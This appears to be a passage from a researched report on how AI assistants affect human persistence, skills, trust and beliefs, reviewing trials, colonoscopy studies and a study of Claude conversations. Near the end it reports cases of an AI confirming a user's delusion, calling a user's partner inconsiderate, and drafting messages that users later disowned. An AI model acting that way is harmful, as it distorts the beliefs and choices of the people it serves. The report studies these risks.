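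Free food is a closer animal parallel, since it is pleasant and arrives without effort. Maier and Seligman originally predicted that food an animal couldn't control would interfere with later learning, as shock did. But *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test* (Job, 1987) lists experiments on pigeons and rats in which free food slowed learning, others in which it had no effect, and a few in which it helped.

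Job then ran an experiment with 40 rats. Some earned each food pellet by pressing a bar, while others received pellets at the same times whatever they did. All the rats then had to learn to alternate left and right turns in a maze. The rats that had received free pellets took 65 trials on average, compared with 41 for those that had earned their food and 53 for rats that had done neither. But the free-pellet rats ran through the maze just as fast as the others, so they showed no sign of laziness. They were also not significantly slower to learn than rats that had found all their pellets waiting in a cup. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck likewise doubted that free food makes animals lazy. Pigeons in their experiment pecked less after getting free food, but the researchers attributed this to competing responses.

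A person who types a question and gets an answer is arguably more like the rats that pressed a bar for each pellet than the rats that got free food, and the rats that pressed the bar learned the maze fastest.

The 2016 version of the theory fits AI assistance worse in one way, because getting correct answers quickly is not a prolonged bad event. It fits better in another, because if animals have to learn that they have control, a student who never struggles through a hard problem may miss an experience that would have steadied him in the exam. That would be missed learning, though, and experiments that gave rats electric shocks are weak evidence about students taking a programming exam.

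To apply the term "learned helplessness" literally, researchers would have to show that using an assistant leads people to expect their own effort to fail, not just to be slow or tedious. They would also have to show that this expectation stops people from trying tasks where effort would work.

The best test would copy the design of the dog experiment. People in one group would get the assistant's answer only after making a serious attempt. Each would be paired with someone in a second group who got the same answers at the same moments regardless of what they did. If the second group later gave up sooner than the first, lack of control would be the likely cause. If both groups gave up equally soon, and sooner than people who got no answers, the answers themselves would more likely be the cause.

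### The 2026 trials

The most direct evidence that people give up sooner after using an assistant comes from three randomised trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026). The trials' 1,222 participants received a flat fee.

In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, people in the AI group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. The researchers had told participants that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not when. The control group had no AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong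 answers.

With the assistant, the AI group solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. But on the final three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Some of this gap is probably an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the control group had shrunk from 163 to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. So the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions to begin with.

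The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to those easy problems and disappeared before the final problems. The third trial used the same approach for reading comprehension. Its 201 participants answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without GPT-5, and then three more alone.

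The table gives the results for the final three problems of each trial. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI vs control | Effect size | Skipped, AI vs control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% vs 74% | −0.45 | 20% vs 11% | 0.27 |
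| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% vs 77% | −0.20 | 10% vs 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs 1% | 0.42 |

The second trial is the best guide for fractions, and its effect is less than half the size of the first trial's. Each person had three final problems, so a gap of six percentage points means about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. That effect is small, but it is large for a session of about 15 minutes.

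The evidence that people did worse without the assistant is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner. People solved significantly fewer problems in all three trials, but the largest trial didn't find a significant rise in skipping. The case for reduced persistence therefore rests on the first trial, which had faulty exclusions, and on a trial of 168 people answering reading questions. Even if we accept the skip rates, skipping accounts for only about half of the shortfall in each trial. The rest came from wrong answers by people who tried.

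### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 61% had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it.

People who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%. The difference between the answer and hint groups had an effect size of about 0.3 for both solving and skipping. From the easy problems at the start to the final ones, the solve rate fell by 11 percentage points among people who had asked for answers and rose by 5 points among those who had asked for hints.

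Participants chose for themselves whether to ask the assistant for hints or answers, and Liu and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups are not necessarily causal. The results therefore don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but success on easy problems is weak evidence of who would persist with hard ones.

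The people who ignored the assistant show how much these choices matter. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, with no more help. The unused assistant can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or determined from the start. There were only 37 of them, but their lead over the control group was as large as the answer-seekers' deficit.

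We can still make a rough estimate from the random assignment. If the assistant made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the average loss of 6 points came from the other 88%, who lost about 7 points on average. If the hint-seekers also lost nothing, the answer-seekers lost about 10. But the hint-seekers may have been more motivated than average and might have beaten the control group if they had worked alone, in which case only matching it was a loss. To find out, a trial would have to assign hints and answers at random, as some studies of AI tutors do.

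### Why people might have given up sooner

Lack of practice is the simplest explanation for the results. Before the final problems, people in the control group had worked on at least 11 fraction problems themselves and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. Many people in the AI group had copied their answers from the AI. In both fraction trials, the first of the final problems was identical to an earlier one, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5.

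Practice could explain some of the skipping as well, because someone who can't see how to begin a problem has a good reason to skip it. Liu and colleagues, however, treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, since wrong answers carried no penalty. Practice is a less convincing explanation in the reading trial, because most adults won't become much better readers by answering five questions.

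Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. One is that getting answers from an assistant in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, and working alone feels like more effort than it did before. A person might expect to finish a fraction problem in ten seconds and decide after thirty that she is stuck. Or she might know that it takes two minutes, but find those minutes more unpleasant because the work just before was easy.

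They also suggest that people who don't work alone never find out what they are capable of. This comes closest to learned helplessness, because people who underestimate themselves may expect their effort to fail. But we can't tell from a skip rate whether someone skipped because they expected to fail or because they couldn't be bothered.

People may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. In the second and third trials, the control group had a sidebar that disappeared too, which was meant to make the two groups' experience more alike. But that sidebar held only worked examples they had already seen or general reading tips, and few people would miss those as much as GPT-5.

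Whether users are harmed depends partly on which explanation is right. Annoyance passes, and missed practice mainly harms people who need or want the skill, such as the student but not the houseplant-shop owner. A changed sense of how long work should take would be more worrying because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it could reinforce itself. Each task a person handed over would make the next one seem more tiresome to do alone, so she could come to depend on the assistant while her skills were still intact.

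The payment also makes it hard to apply the results to the student. Participants earned the same whether they solved the final problems or skipped them, so skipping was a sensible way to finish early. This was true in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but a student whose degree depends on the answer has much more reason to persist. No group used a calculator or a printed answer key, either. Copying from one of those might have had the same effect, so the trials can't show that AI assistants are worse in this respect than older tools.

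Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use over months or years may be "profound and difficult to reverse". That is possible, but they measured performance only minutes after people lost access to the assistant. Testing people again the next day would show whether the effect lasts a day, and would help to distinguish between the explanations. By then the annoyance and the contrast with easier work should mostly have worn off, but people who had missed the practice would still lack it.

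## Skills that fade and skills never learned

The grant writer's case is an example of deskilling, because she could write a good application before she had an assistant and lost the ability by not using it. The programming student never learned to program, because the assistant wrote the scripts he would have learned from. Some researchers call this kind of missed learning "never-skilling".

Deskilling is easier to notice than a skill never learned. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that when a skill fades, there are earlier results to compare with. The grant writer can reread an application from three years ago and try to write another like it. The student's coursework looks good, but he has no earlier work to compare it with, and nobody can compare him with the programmer he would otherwise have become. His tutors would have to test him without the assistant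 to find out what he has missed.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of practice records from the programming site Codeforces, points out that one programmer may use AI in place of practice while another uses it to practise better. Both can produce the same code, so you can't tell from the finished code how a programmer used AI.

The process is much the same in both cases. Before the grant writer had an assistant, some of her paragraphs came out wrong and she had to work out why. Now the assistant's first draft is usually acceptable, so she no longer writes or fixes paragraphs herself. When a funder rejects an application, she learns something about the assistant's draft but very little about her own judgement. The student doesn't write the loop or see it crash, so he doesn't discover which of his ideas about loops was mistaken.

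The grant writer's remedy is to start drafting again, but the student needs teaching as well as practice, and by then his course may be over.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those from the AI-free days in the three months afterwards.

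The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

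There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have spent less. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as often happens by chance after an unusually good spell.

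Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate without it before the system was introduced. Perhaps they had come to rely on the system so heavily that it couldn't make up for their inattention. But a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI, without any loss of skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is less persuasive, because advanced adenomas tend to be larger and a less attentive doctor might still see them.

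Even if the effect is real, it may not be a loss of ability. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise spotting less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating can probably recover faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

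In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Whether the skill comes back

The closest thing to a test of recovery is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

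| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI phase as before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't show a lost skill returning, because nobody measured the doctors' unaided performance during the AI phase to see whether it had fallen. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results either, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to lose skill from using it. The trial is still evidence against a large and lasting loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors excludes a fall as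 big as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different growths.

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain. But their patients in the last phase were older, and after adjustment the difference from the first phase almost disappears. The doctors also had about 17 more months of experience by then. They might have improved more without the AI, but the trial can't rule this in or out because it had no group of trainees who worked without it throughout.

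People can lose skills they leave unused for much longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but it is unknown how much faster they would relearn after years of using an AI assistant. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

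### Learning a new programming library

The evidence for missed learning is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

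The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but the effect is large either way (Cohen's d of 0.74). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

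The typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio concepts that the quiz also covered. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think that the people without AI learned from fixing their own mistakes. Typing alone doesn't seem to help, because people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

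Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
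| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. But they chose that approach themselves and may have been better programmers to begin with, and the best score in the table comes from only two people. Self-selection also affected the comparison of hints and answers in the persistence trials.

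The participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and they were paid a flat fee and told to work fast. An engineer who needed Trio for her job might have tried harder to understand it. Some people in the AI group said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They noticed this only after taking a quiz, and the student might get no such warning before his exam.

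Correlations in two other experiments suggest that the damage comes from asking for help instead of trying. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. People who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly on average without it, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had never asked. Lighter users did no worse than those who had never asked. In a similar experiment, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026), people's gains depended on how much effort they made alone. Once the researchers accounted for that effort, the number of requests for help made no difference.

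Over longer periods, the results conflict. In a 12-week randomised trial, described in INSEAD Knowledge by one of its researchers, more than 200 chess students received automatic AI tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they liked. Those who could ask for help improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which those who had used an assistant did better on an unaided test and kept most of the gain a week later. People who had used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

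School and university records could eventually show how long such losses last. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

A smaller study has had far more publicity than its evidence justifies. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine, and a third neither. According to The Decoder, most were students and had 20 minutes per essay. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays,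 and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions, and those who went from ChatGPT to writing alone still showed reduced connectivity, an effect the researchers call "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers may have run as many as 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they corrected for running so many. The study's paper gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. And people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used nothing, which fits poorly with the idea that people build up more debt as they take more help.

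Brain connectivity and the ability to quote one's own essay are both weak measures of skill. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences will find them hard to quote, whether or not they could write a good essay without it. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence in the study that using ChatGPT made people perform worse.

### When a lost skill is a harm

An engineer who never masters Trio may never need it. On Feinberg's account, lacking a skill harms a person only if she has a stake in it, and she can have one in three main ways.

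Someone who relies on an assistant may still need the skill it replaces. An engineer might lose his job after two years of letting an assistant write his code, then find that employers interview candidates without AI. His old ability would matter a great deal to him, however good the assistant is. Such interviews may be common. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of the world's organisations would require "AI-free" skills assessments.

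How much the engineer is harmed by losing a skill depends on how quickly he can regain it. In the worked example, each month without the assistant left the grant writer 3 units worse off if she had lost her skill than if she had kept it. If she loses access for six months and never regains the skill, she is 18 units worse off. If she regains it after a month of practice, she is only 3 units worse off. But if she loses access for just one month, she is 3 units worse off either way, because the month is over by the time she regains the skill. The engineer can practise before his interviews, but a doctor whose AI system fails during a colonoscopy has no time to, although the harm in that case falls mainly on the patient.

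A user may also need the skill to check the assistant's work. Suppose a translator signs off contracts that an assistant has translated from German. She doesn't miss translating and is never without the assistant. But her German is getting rusty, and she approves a contract in which "may" should have been "must". She is liable for the mistake, which she would have caught two years earlier. To protect herself, she needs to read German closely, but she doesn't need to write it well. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for a similar reason.

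A person may also have valued being able to do the task herself. Suppose a man has written to his brother every month for thirty years and is proud of his letters. He starts letting an assistant draft them, and after a year he can't get past the first line by himself. His brother likes the new letters just as much, but the man has lost an ability he cared about.

None of these applies to a historian who used to know by heart how six journals wanted their references formatted, but has forgotten now that an assistant does it. She could look the rules up in a few minutes, anyone can check a reference against the journal's own sample, and she always hated the job, so she is no worse off for having been deskilled. The student has a stake of all three kinds.

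### If the models keep improving

A defender of AI assistants may reply that these skills matter less with every new model, and that nobody will need to check German contracts or write code in an interview once AI does both almost perfectly.

This may be true in the end, but things can get worse first. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how the more reliable a system is, the more it erodes the skills people need when it fails. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 contracts, and the translator, still in practice, catches nine of them, so one gets through. A better model makes only two mistakes per 100 contracts, but by now she is out of practice and catches only a fifth of them, so 1.6 get through on average. With a model that makes one mistake in 200 contracts, only 0.5 per 100 get through even if she checks nothing.

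At that point the reply is largely right about her. She could still catch most of the remaining mistakes by staying in practice, but that takes time, which would be worth spending for a contract that could bankrupt somebody and not for a newsletter. A second AI system might also check the work, if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

But better models don't help the man who wanted to write his own letters. They don't help much in interviews either, as long as employers keep banning AI from them.

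The student has to decide whether to learn to program before anyone knows if the forecast is right. If he learns and the skill turns out to be worthless, he has wasted a lot of evenings. If he doesn't learn and turns out to need the skill, he has used up the years he had set aside for learning it and will have to learn it while earning a living.

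## Depending on an AI for beliefs and decisions

The translator whose German is fading could once check a contract herself, but people could never check most of what they believe. The houseplant-shop owner takes an assistant's word that her customers' details are safe, and she also takes doctors' word that smoking causes lung cancer. If it is reasonable for her to trust the doctors, it might be reasonable to trust the assistant too.

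### Why deferring can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking is linked to cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that people can have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to think that somebody else has the evidence. A patient who knows that her cardiologist trained for years and examined her carefully has such reasons, even if she couldn't follow the explanation.

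Hardwig goes further and argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Kant made it a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig thinks anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient shouldn't diagnose herself, even after reading up on her illness. She can raise objections, but she has to let the expert judge whether they are any good.

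Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years on collecting the data alone, and many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them.

He accepts that laypeople can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who is biased, lying or covering for a colleague. When even the best experts disagree, he says, a layperson should suspend judgement if she can. He also concedes that fake experts will sometimes fool her, however careful she is.

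Some of this may not carry over to AI assistants. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, and he holds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If an assistant correctly reports the result of a medical trial, the chain ends with the researchers who ran it, but an assistant can also make up a trial that nobody ran, and the two answers may look the same. Users can seldom check what an answer is based on, so their reasons for trusting it have to come mostly from how often such answers are right.

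### The case for thinking for oneself

An AI's good track record can seem to justify deferring to it completely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument that if a system is right more often than you are, you should replace your reasons with its answer, because mixing that answer with your own opinion risks making you less accurate.

Lange rejects this conclusion. The system may have missed something the user knows, but its record makes it tempting to assume that it took everything into account. AI systems also mostly lack warning signs such as a human expert's hesitation, though an assistant can at least express doubt. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis cannot justify it when somebody questions it.

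Lange thinks users should treat a reliable system's answer as a strong reason and weigh it with their own reasons. In Lange's view, they should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the field where it has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or they have information that the system probably didn't consider. In those cases, they should withhold or reconsider their trust.

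Lange grants that deference is the right default where a system has a well-established advantage, and Hardwig grants that people can choose some subjects on which to think for themselves. They disagree about a patient who knows something relevant. Lange would let her resist the system's answer, while Hardwig would have her mention the fact and let the expert decide whether it matters. With an assistant, she can at least type in the missing fact and ask again.

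Thinking for oneself has benefits besides accuracy. Someone who has worked out why a policy is a mistake can defend her view and notice when circumstances change. She can't do either very well if she has merely accepted the conclusion. Hardwig answers that life is too short to understand everything this way. That is true, but it leaves plenty of time to understand the things one cares most about.

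### When trust is appropriate

Trust in a source is appropriate when the source is reliable and the trust would change if the source's reliability changed. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude include a similar condition.

Suppose a volunteer at an advice charity answers questions about consumer rights. On his own he is right 70% of the time, and his AI assistant is right 90% of the time. If he passes on all its answers, he is right 90% of the time. If he catches and corrects half of its errors, he gets to 95%.

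The charity then starts taking questions about local parking rules, which differ from town to town. The volunteer would still be right 70% of the time on his own, but the assistant is now right only 60% of the time. If he doesn't notice and keeps passing on its answers, he does worse than if he had never used it.

| What the volunteer does | Consumer rights | Parking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 70% |
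| Accepts every answer | 90% | 60% |
| Corrects half of the errors | 95% | 80% |

The bottom row assumes that he never "corrects" an answer that was right. Out of 100 consumer questions, he fixes five of the assistant's ten errors. If he also spoils more than five of its 90 right answers, accepting everything would have been better. On parking questions he fixes 20 errors, so he would have to spoil more than 20 right answers before accepting everything was better. The better an assistant is, the easier it is to do harm by second-guessing it, and this is the strongest point in favour of complete deference.

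Noticing the change would also improve his overall accuracy only slightly. If a fifth of his questions are about parking, he is right 84% of the time when he accepts every answer and 86% when he uses his own judgement for parking. But the extra errors all affect people who asked about parking. And since nothing would make him stop, he would go on accepting the answers if they got much worse.

He can meet the condition without checking every answer. He could look up 20 parking answers on the council's website. About eight will be wrong if the assistant is right 60% of the time, and about two if it is as accurate on parking as on consumer rights. He could also rely on somebody else's tests, much as Hardwig's patient asks other doctors about a cardiologist.

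### Whether people adjust their trust

Experiments suggest that people adjust their trust in an AI too little when nobody tells them how they are doing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

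In Shaw and Nave's research, people without an AI assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

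The term makes the effect on accuracy sound worse than it was. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people did slightly better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with none. The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the assistant averaged 77% confidence in their answers and those without it 65%, so confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence also didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

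In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. So people can learn to tell good advice from bad more reliably, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. The grant writer waits months for a funder's decision and may never learn which paragraph hurt her application.

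Even the people with pay and feedback would have done slightly worse than a volunteer who accepts everything, if they had treated his 90% reliable assistant as they treated their own. Out of 100 answers, they would have kept about 83 of the 90 right ones and fixed at most four of the ten errors, so they would have ended with at most about 87 right answers to his 90. But they might well have rejected fewer answers from a better assistant.

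People also seem to lose the habit of suspending judgement, which Hardwig recommends when experts disagree. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit ignorance after getting AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so it is unknown whether the effect is as large with an assistant that is usually right. With such an assistant, answering more often would usually be sensible.

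### Handing over a value judgement

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how much notice she has to give on her flat and whether she should leave her boyfriend.

The answer to the question about notice is in her lease, and a lawyer could check it. The question about her boyfriend depends on what she wants from a relationship and how much his behavior bothers her. The assistant knows only what she has typed, perhaps just after an argument. Such questions also have no answer key, so nobody can measure how often the assistant gets them right, and she can't tell how much to trust it. Researchers could ask people a year later whether they were glad they took its advice, but people tend to accept the choices they've made, and they never see how the alternative would have gone.

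She can still take advice. Part of her question is factual, such as whether she could afford the rent alone or whether men who behave like this tend to stop. An outsider may also notice her fear of him when she has grown used to it. The assistant can help with all of this and still leave her to decide how much each consideration matters. She has the best claim to decide because she will live with the result and because, on views like Raz's, shaping her own life is part of what makes it go better. But if she is in danger, getting her to safety comes before helping her clarify her values, as Sharma and colleagues also say of users in crisis.

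Whether her decision is really hers depends on what she took from the script, though some people would say that a decision taken from a script isn't. If she had already decided to leave and asked only for help with the wording, the decision is as much hers as a politician's policy is his when somebody else writes the speech. If the assistant advised her to leave and she recognised its reasons as things that had bothered her for months, it influenced her the way friends often do. The decision is still hers, even though she might not have made it that evening without the assistant.

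The claim is most convincing if she sent the message because the assistant told her to and could explain why she was leaving only by repeating its words. In that case, her own values had little to do with her decision. A useful test is whether she would have refused advice that conflicted with something she cared about. But even if she wouldn't have, she is still responsible for sending the message, and her boyfriend would be right to treat it as coming from her.

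Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and later disowned the messages with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This is some evidence that people can act against their own values when they follow an AI's script. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and they may be tempted to blame the assistant when a message is badly received.

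### Belief offloading

Someone who asks only for help with wording may come away with a new belief. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a user who asks how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. The assistant drafts a message but also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument on that basis, and interprets later events the same way.

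Guingrich and colleagues call this belief offloading and give three conditions for it. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI system's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other situations. They contrast offloading with delegation, in which someone asks the system to collect the arguments but makes up their own mind. A person has offloaded a belief if they hold it mainly because the system endorsed it, or still hold it because the system keeps affirming it.

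The definition is a little inconsistent, because the paper first requires all three conditions and later says that a belief may count before it has lasted. It also seems to cover ordinary friendship, since a friend who calls the partner inconsiderate can start the same chain of events. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system frames or generates a claim that the user wouldn't have reached alone, rather than merely passing on a belief that someone already holds, but friends do that too.

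The three conditions therefore describe how people pick up beliefs from others, but they don't explain when this is bad. Among the paper's concerns, the best candidate for an explanation is that people may be unable to say, in their own terms, why they believe what they do, and would then have trouble telling when to give a belief up. Guingrich and colleagues also worry that a system that remembers earlier conversations will tend to reinforce what a user already thinks, and that offloaded beliefs will spread to people who never used an assistant.

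Their last concern does set AI systems apart from friends, because millions of people consult the same few systems and their beliefs may converge without any discussion. Suppose 101 people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will almost certainly be right. If they all accept the answer of one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Real people's errors are never fully independent, so the majority would actually lose less accuracy than in this example.

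Guingrich and colleagues offer a theory and no measurements, and they leave open how large these effects are and which way they go.

### What happens in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, gives some idea of how often people hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really do so. Or it might distort her action by drafting a public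 comment for her that misstates her position.

By this definition, people can be disempowered without losing any ability, and deferring to someone else doesn't necessarily disempower them. But a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential". By their own account, this category is broad enough to include a visit to the doctor, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it.

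The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time on a test set. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
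|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases include an AI confirming a user's delusion and a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. They are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 cases daily. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

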